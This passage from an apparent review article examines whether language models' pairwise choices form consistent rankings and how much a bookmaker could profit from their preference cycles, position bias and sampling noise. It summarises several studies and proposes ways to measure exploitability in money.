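One of Chawla and colleagues' examples would be harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If this is a true majority cycle, it breaks even the weak condition, and noise around one ranking cannot produce it. But 50 items contain 19,600 triples, so a single example proves little. Comparing the number of such cycles with the number expected from sampling error alone would be more useful.

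### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is a mixture model with up to five sets of utilities, each with its own probability. For each answer, the model picks one set, then either tosses a coin or applies the logistic rule to that set's utilities. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the probability and 5 if five rankings share it equally.

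| | Moral choices | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

(The starred estimates are less reliable because the fitting procedure didn't settle down properly.)

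The human answers to the moral task, which came from many people, gave an effective number of 2.57 rankings. A ranking that protects children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, one that protects doctors and executives had 26%, and a third ranking had the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 had a single ranking, which resembled the first.

Some of the variation on factual questions looks more like confusion than disagreement about values. DeepSeek-R1's most heavily weighted ranking put Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population, while two of its other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third.

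Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single logistic ranking, with or without coin tosses. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and moral choices.

But this comparison leaves out noise that varies from pair to pair. Many choosers who satisfy moderate transitivity also fit some mixture of rankings. A mixture could therefore fit better than a single logistic ranking even if the language model had only one ranking and its choices were noisier for some pairs than others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

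Their results give other reasons for doubt. OLMo had one of the largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, at 7.7 points, yet the fitted mixture had only one ranking there. A single logistic ranking with coin tosses always satisfies the strong condition, so something outside the fitted model must cause those violations. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on moral choices is almost at the limit of five, and in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

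The mixture also combined answers from all four wordings and both orders. A model with a different ranking for each wording would therefore appear to have several rankings, even if it never switched rankings within a wording.

Comparing Denver with other cities might separate the explanations. If DeepSeek-R1 sometimes places Denver near the top and otherwise near the bottom, it should rank Denver above the tenth-largest city about as often as above the thirtieth-largest. If its estimate of Denver's population instead varies along one wide bell curve, it should rank Denver above the thirtieth-largest city more often than above the tenth-largest.

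### Moral wrongs, one set at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used exact choice probabilities. They asked five models which of two short scenes was morally worse, such as a man whipping his pony or a coach celebrating with the team that has just beaten his own. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. The researchers presented six blocks of scenes, ranging from more to less severe, in two orders each. This gave 12 sets of 21 pairs for each model, or 60 sets in all.

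The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first token, at a temperature of 1. This avoided sampling error, so each set either passed or failed each test.

Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) satisfied weak transitivity and so had a single majority ranking. Only 8 (13%) had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2. A program tested whether each set could come from a mixture of rankings by searching for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles that would reproduce the 21 probabilities exactly. It found such weights for 13 sets (22%).

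The set-by-set results show how the tests overlap.

| | Fits a mixture of rankings | Fits no mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Has a majority ranking | 13 | 23 |
| Has a majority cycle | 0 | 24 |

None of the 60 sets has a majority cycle that a mixture of rankings explains, as the choices of Jim's adviser do, so that cell is empty. As He and Natenzon prove, one ranking can describe anyone who satisfies weak transitivity if the noise may vary freely from pair to pair. This description is very permissive. It covers 36 sets, including all 13 that fit a mixture. The other 24 sets have majority cycles and fit neither explanation.

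The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise how little order they found. If a coin flip decided the majority in each of a set's 21 pairs, only 0.24% of sets would have a ranking.

A model that is nearly certain of its choices can fail the mixture test over a small inconsistency. If it chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, it fails if it chooses A over C only 95% of the time. Llama 4 failed the test on a set where it followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. More sets would pass at a higher temperature.

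### How pooling creates order

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a majority ranking and passed the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini's averaged set passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets had.

This can happen because averaging choosers who fit no mixture can produce one who does, although averaging mixtures always gives another mixture. For example, Bob's adviser fits no mixture, and neither does a colleague with exactly the opposite tastes, but their average is a coin-flipper, who fits one.

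Pooling can also eliminate a majority ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for A over B, B over C and A over C, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs. Each set has a majority ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

They call the orderly pooled result an artifact. That is a fair criticism of averaging over the six blocks, because the blocks ask about different scenes. But they also averaged over the two presentation orders, which is a standard way to reduce position bias. That bias was severe in some sets. When they reversed the order in Grok's fourth block, 18 of the 21 pairs had a different winner, which means that the same position won both times in those pairs. Across all the models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 blocks. Some of the disorder in the separate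 sets may therefore come from position rather than from the model's view of the scenes. Averaging the two orders separately for each block would be a fairer test.

GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth block, although Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings matched no individual set. The models may share a ranking because they respond to how bad each scene is rather than to the principle it violates, since human raters had judged the scenes of physical harm more serious than the scenes of disloyalty in every block.

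### Improved options that do worse

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports results that neither explanation easily accounts for. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements. A better version should win against a given statement at least as often as a worse one does. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, this held across all seven versions in only 41.3% of cases. Reasoning raised the figure to 58.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, so coherence didn't simply increase with scale.

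Suppose a model always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but picks it over the pony less often than it picks the plain bicycle over the pony. These choices violate the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings cannot explain them. They also violate moderate transitivity, so the moderate utility model cannot explain them either.

The test is strict, however, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero. When a model answered without reasoning, the ten repeats would mostly give the same answer, so each win rate rests on little more than two distinct answers. They had used GPT-5.5 to check that the better versions were better, but the models under test may sometimes have ranked them differently.

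### Why the studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues asked which model best predicts new answers, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a model fits exactly, so a mixture can do best on the first test and still fail the second. Chawla and colleagues' mixture, including its coin tosses and logistic noise, is a special case of the mixtures that Wasson and colleagues tested. It therefore can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed, although it might still predict them better than a single logistic ranking.

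The studies also obtained their probabilities differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled answers at each model's default temperature, and some of their models reasoned first. That reasoning might favour children one time and law-abiding pedestrians the next, in effect choosing a ranking before the model answers. When the answer is the first token, the model has no earlier step in which to do this. Both studies could therefore be right about their own models. But reasoning can't be the only cause of multiple rankings, because Qwen 2.5 answers directly and still had an effective 4.48 rankings on half-lives.

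Running both methods on the same models and items would remove some of these differences. The most informative patterns would be these.

| Finding in the exact probabilities | One ranking, equal noise | One ranking, moderate utility | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity fails, moderate holds | ruled out | possible | usually possible |
| A majority cycle within the triangle inequality | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
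| The triangle inequality fails | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Moderate transitivity would be a demanding test with 50 items. He and Natenzon count the possible orderings of the choice probabilities from highest to lowest. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that weak transitivity allows, and the share approaches zero as the number of options grows. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) already compares weak transitivity with a mixture of rankings on sampled answers, using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support one model over another.

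Choice probabilities for separate pairs can't show whether a ranking lasts, so researchers would have to ask several questions in one conversation. If DeepSeek-R1 settles on a ranking at the start of each conversation and keeps it, Denver should beat nearly all the mid-sized cities in some conversations and almost none in others. If each answer has fresh noise, Denver's wins should be spread more evenly across conversations. However, the model's earlier answers would be in its context, and it may repeat them just to be consistent.

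### What a bookmaker would do

Nobody trades moral wrongs or city populations, though a bookmaker could look up populations in the census and bet on them. But suppose a model chose between goods in the same ways.

If the model had one ranking, with logistic noise of the same scale s for every pair, the bookmaker could earn at most 0.278s per offer in the long run. If the noise depended on the pair, he would look for the pairs that are hardest to compare. With a noise scale of $1 for two similar mugs and $5 for a mug and a concert ticket, he could earn at most an average of 28 cents per offer on the mugs and $1.39 on the mug and the ticket.

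If the model has several rankings, the bookmaker could make money without any noise. Suppose the model draws one of Jim's adviser's three rankings for each answer, and each step up a ranking is worth $1. In the profitable direction, every swap the model accepts moves it up exactly one step, so the bookmaker can charge 99 cents. The model will accept two thirds of the time, which earns him 66 cents per offer before costs. If the model keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation, he can collect at most two fees before he has to start a new conversation.

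Majority cycles like those in 24 of Wasson and colleagues' sets would be even more useful to the bookmaker if they persisted when he charged a fee. He might also exploit position bias, even if the model's values contained no cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. They interpret this as indifference and record it as a 50% chance for each. That is correct when averaged over both orders, but a bookmaker chooses the order. If position also decided the answer at $2,500 and at $4,000, he could sell the model the car for $4,000 and buy it back for $2,500 by listing the trade he wanted first each time.

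Stated preferences don't show that a model would give anything up to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work for the outcome the model had ranked higher 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Direct instructions to try hard improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were able to do better.

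A model that shops on someone's behalf does have to name prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and for exchanging one item for another, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Suppose a model values one item at $30 and another at $20, but would pay $15 to exchange the cheaper item for the more expensive one. A trader who could hold the model to these prices could sell it the cheaper item for $20, charge $15 for the exchange and buy back the more expensive item for $30, making a profit of $5.

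## Measuring how exploitable a language model is: cycle counts, fees and temperature

A trader could collect the calculated $5 profit from a model's inconsistent prices only if the model traded at every price it gave. Most measures of how exploitable language models are have the same limitation. Researchers count the cycles in a model's choices, or calculate which bets would beat its stated probabilities, without trading or betting against the model. The relevant measure for a bookmaker is the average profit per offer, after costs, when the model answers each new offer afresh.

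### Cycles among playing cards

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues counted the preference cycles of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to improve their decks. They described a state of the game, drew six cards at random, and asked the model which card it would rather have from every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They set the temperature to zero and used 50 sets of cards for each of six prompts.

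GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo under every prompt. The researchers then showed each model one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to keep or remove it. GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers were testing whether a model would change its own preferences if given the chance, so they didn't need trades or fees. But a model can say it wants to remove a cycle and still make the same choices the next time.

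The counts are also hard to interpret, because they include cycles of every length and these overlap. If a model ranks six cards consistently but takes the worst over the best, that one answer creates 15 cycles. Flipping a coin once for each pair produces 17 on average. If each pair is shown in both orders and the answers count separately, a model that always takes the first card listed has 409 cycles, although it has no preference among the cards.

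Lucassen and colleagues considered a better measure, the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle, but rejected it as too hard to compute. That is true for large sets, but six cards have only 720 possible rankings, and a computer can quickly check a model's answers against all of them.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Many researchers use language models as judges to pick the better of two answers to a question. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three such judges on long answers to questions from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. They set the temperature to zero, asked for each judgment three times and took the majority. The judges' choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

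A coin-flipper's choices would form a cycle in 25% of triples, so all three judges did better than chance. But 25% may be the wrong comparison, because Jahan and colleagues describe some triples as "not testable". For example, if B beats both A and C, the choice between A and C can't complete a cycle. Excluding these triples raises the coin-flipper's rate to 33%, and also excluding those in which B loses to both A and C raises it to 50%.

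Sampling noise can't explain many of these cycles, because a model's answers have almost no sampling noise at temperature zero. Position bias may explain some of them. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the accuracy of Gemini and Llama fell by about two percentage points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. GPT-4o also had the fewest cycles, although with only three judges this could be a coincidence.

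### Thirty cycles and no preferences

Suppose a model has no preference among ten items and answers at random about each of the 45 pairs. The ten items form 120 triples, and about 30 of these, give or take five, will be cycles. The maximum possible is 40, so the model looks highly cyclical.

These cycles are no use to a bookmaker. If he asks about all the pairs a second time, he will again find about 30 cycles, but only about four of the original ones will reappear in the same direction. The model will accept each free swap half the time, whichever loop he picks.

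A model might rank ten items firmly, except that its three favourites form a strict cycle. Only one of its 120 triples is a cycle, a rate of less than 1%, yet a bookmaker who finds it can charge nearly the full value of the preference on every swap.

Asking each question several times doesn't help if the bookmaker chooses his loop from the same answers he uses to judge it. Suppose he asks the indifferent model about each pair ten times. There are 240 loops of three items, counting both directions, and on average five of them will show an acceptance rate of at least 70%. When he starts trading around one of those five, its acceptance rate will fall back to 50%.

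### Testing for a ranking

Researchers can use a statistical test, instead of counting cycles, to check whether a model has a majority ranking. Most such tests assume weak stochastic transitivity and look for evidence against it. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* looked for violations in ten Llama models' choices between gambles and found only a few, all in chat and instruct models. The lack of violations in the base models doesn't show that they had firmer preferences, because random answers also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

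Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, uses the failure of weak transitivity, instead of its success, as the null hypothesis. Concluding that weak transitivity holds therefore requires enough evidence from the answers to reject that null.

With three items, the test uses the shares of answers that favour A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle in one direction requires all three probabilities to be at least 1/2, and a cycle in the other direction requires all three to be at most 1/2. To rule out both, the researcher needs at least one share clearly below half and at least one clearly above it. If x is a share and n is the number of answers per pair, the evidence that the true probability isn't 1/2 is

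D(x) = 2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

The researcher adds up D for the shares below half, does the same for the shares above half, and takes the smaller total. With more than three items, the researcher repeats this for every triple and keeps the smallest result. If that result is above 4.23, the researcher concludes that weak transitivity holds. With enough answers per pair, the risk of wrongly concluding this is at most about 5%, however many items there are.

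Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60% of the time. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, only the last share is below half, at 40%, and its D is about 0.04n. D reaches 4.23 at about 105 answers per pair. With that many answers, the test will succeed only about half the time, since the observed share is about as likely to be above 40% as below it. An 80% chance of success takes roughly the following numbers of answers.

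| How often the model picks the better option in each pair | Answers needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 210 |
| 55% | 840 |
| 51% | 21,000 |

Near 50%, halving a preference's distance from an even split quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Toyoda ran simulations with 100 to 900 answers per pair, which is enough for a 60% preference but far too few for one of 51%. But when three items formed a true cycle with 60% on every link, the test never classified them as a ranking in 2,000 runs at each setting.

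With single-token answers, lowering the temperature sharply reduces the number of answers needed. A preference of 55% at a temperature of 1 becomes 73% at 0.2, so about 40 answers per pair are enough instead of 840. The temperature can't be zero, because the test assumes independent answers and repeats at zero are mostly copies. If the probabilities are available, reading them directly is simpler, as Wasson and colleagues did.

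A model that passes the test can still lose money, since noise around a perfectly good ranking costs up to 0.278s per offer.

### Guaranteed profits from bets

Other measures are already expressed in money, at least hypothetical money. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) defines exploitability as the largest profit that a trader can guarantee, per dollar staked, by betting at a model's own probabilities on related statements. The experiment tested four small open models on statements about topics such as capital cities and mountain heights. It took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, so there was no sampling noise.

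Within a single question format, the median profit was between zero and 2.4 cents per dollar, below the 5 cents that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the minimum worth pursuing. Asking about the same statement in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, gave larger profits, averaging 15 cents per dollar for the smallest model and 6.4 cents for the largest. The trader stakes half a dollar on the statement in the format where the model thinks it less likely, and half a dollar against it in the other format, so a profit of 15 cents means a gap of 30 percentage points between the two answers.

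Temperature also affects how much a model loses. Suppose one model gives a statement a probability of 70% in one format and 40% in the other, while a second model gives 90% and 60%. Both lose 15 cents per dollar. If the prices are token probabilities, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the first model's loss to 49 cents and reduces the second model's to less than one cent.

A model can also get a low score by being overconfident. If it is certain about everything and never contradicts itself, the trader has no guaranteed profit, however often the model is wrong. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model was nearly certain about most statements, so part of its good score within each format may come from overconfidence. Training the smallest model against a trader cut its loss on statements and their negations from about 24 cents to 0.3 cents, but in two of the four runs the model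 became less accurate. Some models drifted to 50% on everything, and others to extreme probabilities that were consistent but wrong. When the training also rewarded accuracy, eight of ten runs avoided this.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against 15 models' share-price forecasts. In one example, the forecast probabilities were 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% for the two ranges combined. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the return falls in its range, and is priced at the forecast probability. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. The average profit per dollar staked ran from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

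Every model that allowed the setting ran at temperature 1, but little of GPT-OSS's inconsistency was noise, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. The prompt made more difference. Telling the model that the asker's phone battery was at 70% increased the profit, and asking about all 14 events together nearly eliminated it.

Noise would matter more for a less steady forecaster. Suppose someone's probabilities for an event and its opposite are right on average but have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The calculation would show an average guaranteed profit of 2.8 cents per dollar. A trader could collect this if the forecaster had to honour both quotes, but not if the forecaster gave new ones when the trader came to bet. For this reason, Andrews and Sarkar treat the profits they calculate as a measure of inconsistency, not as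 financial returns.

The unit of loss also matters, because losing 9% of one's wealth is different from losing 9 cents per dollar staked. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's current forecast with the average of the forecasts it will give after learning more. If the two differ by D, a trader can take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth for certain. For example, a model whose forecast for an event is 60% now and will average 50% later has a D of 0.1 and can lose about 9% of its wealth.

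For spending choices, Andrews has reservations about the money pump index because it can jump when a shopper's purchases change only slightly. He prefers an older index that measures how large a saving, as a share of the budget, an observer must ignore before all the contradictions in the choices disappear. In a 2023 experiment he describes, GPT-3.5 averaged below 0.3% on this older index.

### What a fee earns at different temperatures

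None of these experiments charged a model for a swap. According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that models with intransitive preferences are open to money pumps. A simple calculation shows that a pump's earnings would depend on the fee and the temperature.

Suppose a model has a real cycle among three items. Each swap in the bookmaker's direction has a logit advantage of 0.405, so at a temperature of 1 the model accepts a free swap 60% of the time. Every dollar of fee lowers the logit for accepting by 1. At temperature T and fee f, the model accepts with probability

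p = 1/(1 + exp((f − 0.405)/T))

and the bookmaker earns f × p per offer on average. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best fee, his income per offer is simply f − T. The table gives the results before costs. The second column shows how often a single pass through the three pairs produces a cycle when swaps are free.

| Temperature | Passes with a cycle | Best fee | Income per offer | Income from noise alone | Difference |
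|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.8% | $2.65 | 65.1 cents | 55.7 cents | 9.4 cents |
| 1 | 28.0% | $1.38 | 37.8 cents | 27.8 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 0.3 | 51.0% | $0.51 | 21.1 cents | 8.4 cents | 12.7 cents |
| 0.2 | 69.2% | $0.40 | 20.3 cents | 5.6 cents | 14.7 cents |
| 0.1 | 95.0% | $0.32 | 22.5 cents | 2.8 cents | 19.7 cents |
| 0 | 100% | just under $0.405 | nearly 40.5 cents | 0 | nearly 40.5 cents |

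As the temperature falls, the bookmaker's income first drops and then rises. At high temperatures he charges more than the preference is worth and relies on the model accepting by mistake, which happens less often as the temperature falls. At low temperatures he charges less than the preference is worth, and the model accepts more reliably as the temperature falls further. His income is lowest at a temperature of about 0.2, half the logit advantage, where the best fee equals the value of the preference and the model accepts half the time.

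The number of cycles is a poor measure of income. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.2, the number of cycles more than doubles, while the income falls by almost half. The part of the income due to the cycle, shown in the last column, does rise steadily as the temperature falls.

If each offer costs the bookmaker 25 cents, he makes 12.8 cents per offer at a temperature of 1 and about 15.5 cents at 0, but he loses money at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A researcher who tested the model only at 0.2 would conclude that nobody could profit from exploiting it.

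### Running the pump

Real models may not respond to fees so neatly, so a researcher would have to offer the trades and add up the model's losses. The first step is to find candidate cycles, and existing results suggest where to look. The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with ten samples of each question. The models frequently chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects had. A researcher could offer models the same three trades that Lichtenstein made with the student. Since the choices and prices came from separate sessions, the researcher would need to make new offers to find out how much of the inconsistency a trader could exploit.

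The researcher should therefore search for cycles in one set of answers and trade using fresh ones. If the researcher tries ten fees and reports the best result, part of that result will be luck, so the researcher should also test the best fee again on a second batch of offers.

Measuring how much a dollar matters to the model also takes some work. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated from models' choices what they would pay for various features. The estimates differed greatly between models and changed a lot when the questions were paraphrased. A pump that works with one wording may fail with another, so a test should use several wordings for its offers.

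Running the loop in both directions helps to separate a cycle from noise. At a temperature of 1, the model in the table would still pay the bookmaker 20.1 cents per offer in the wrong direction, all of it through mistakes. A profit in one direction is therefore weaker evidence of a cycle than a difference between the two directions. This comparison requires the best fee for each swap, because with a single fee even a trader with a fixed ranking can pay more in one direction, as happened with the postcard, the pen and the mug.

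The order of the options matters just as much. Suppose a model has no preference among the items but adds one logit to whichever option comes first. If the bookmaker always lists the swap before the option to refuse, he can earn 56.7 cents per offer at a temperature of 1 and nearly $1 at zero. This is more than he could earn from the real cycle in the table. If he lists the swap second, he earns 12 cents at a temperature of 1 and nothing at zero. A researcher who wants to measure the model's preferences should use each order equally often. One who wants to know how much a bookmaker could take should also report the result for the order that earns the bookmaker more, since he can choose the order.

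For the noise baseline, the researcher can charge the same model to swap between two items that it chooses about equally often, whichever is listed first. A swap for an identical item would be too easy to refuse, just as few people would pay $1.28 for nothing. The baseline should use the same wording and temperature as the pump, but its fee should be optimized separately.

The researcher should repeat all this at several temperatures, including the one users normally get. Some providers don't let researchers set the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar couldn't set it for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested. For such models, the baseline is the main way to tell how much of the profit comes from noise.

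Calculations of the bookmaker's profit have to include the cost of refused offers and the value of the model's final holdings. Otherwise they overstate his profit when, for example, he has just swapped a mug for a less valuable postcard. It also makes sense to run some loops in a single conversation and others with a new conversation for each offer, because a model with its earlier trades in context may detect the pump and stop trading.

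The number of offers needed depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 1, it takes about 520 offers in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the income of 37.8 cents for the model in the table from the noise baseline of 27.8 cents. At 0.1, about ten should be enough. But hundreds of offers about the same three mugs, in the same words, show only how the model treats those mugs and those words, so the margin of error should be based on the variation between sets of items and wordings. Andrews and Sarkar handled a similar problem by treating all the questions about one trading date as a group when they calculated their margins of error.

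A researcher could also let a program look for the weaknesses. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) trains an opponent to make as much profit as it can from a model in economic games, such as an auction in which the bidders can negotiate first. The opponent learns only from its profit, so it can find tricks that no one thought to test. But it may profit by persuading the model or bargaining better, so its profit alone doesn't show whether the model had a preference cycle.
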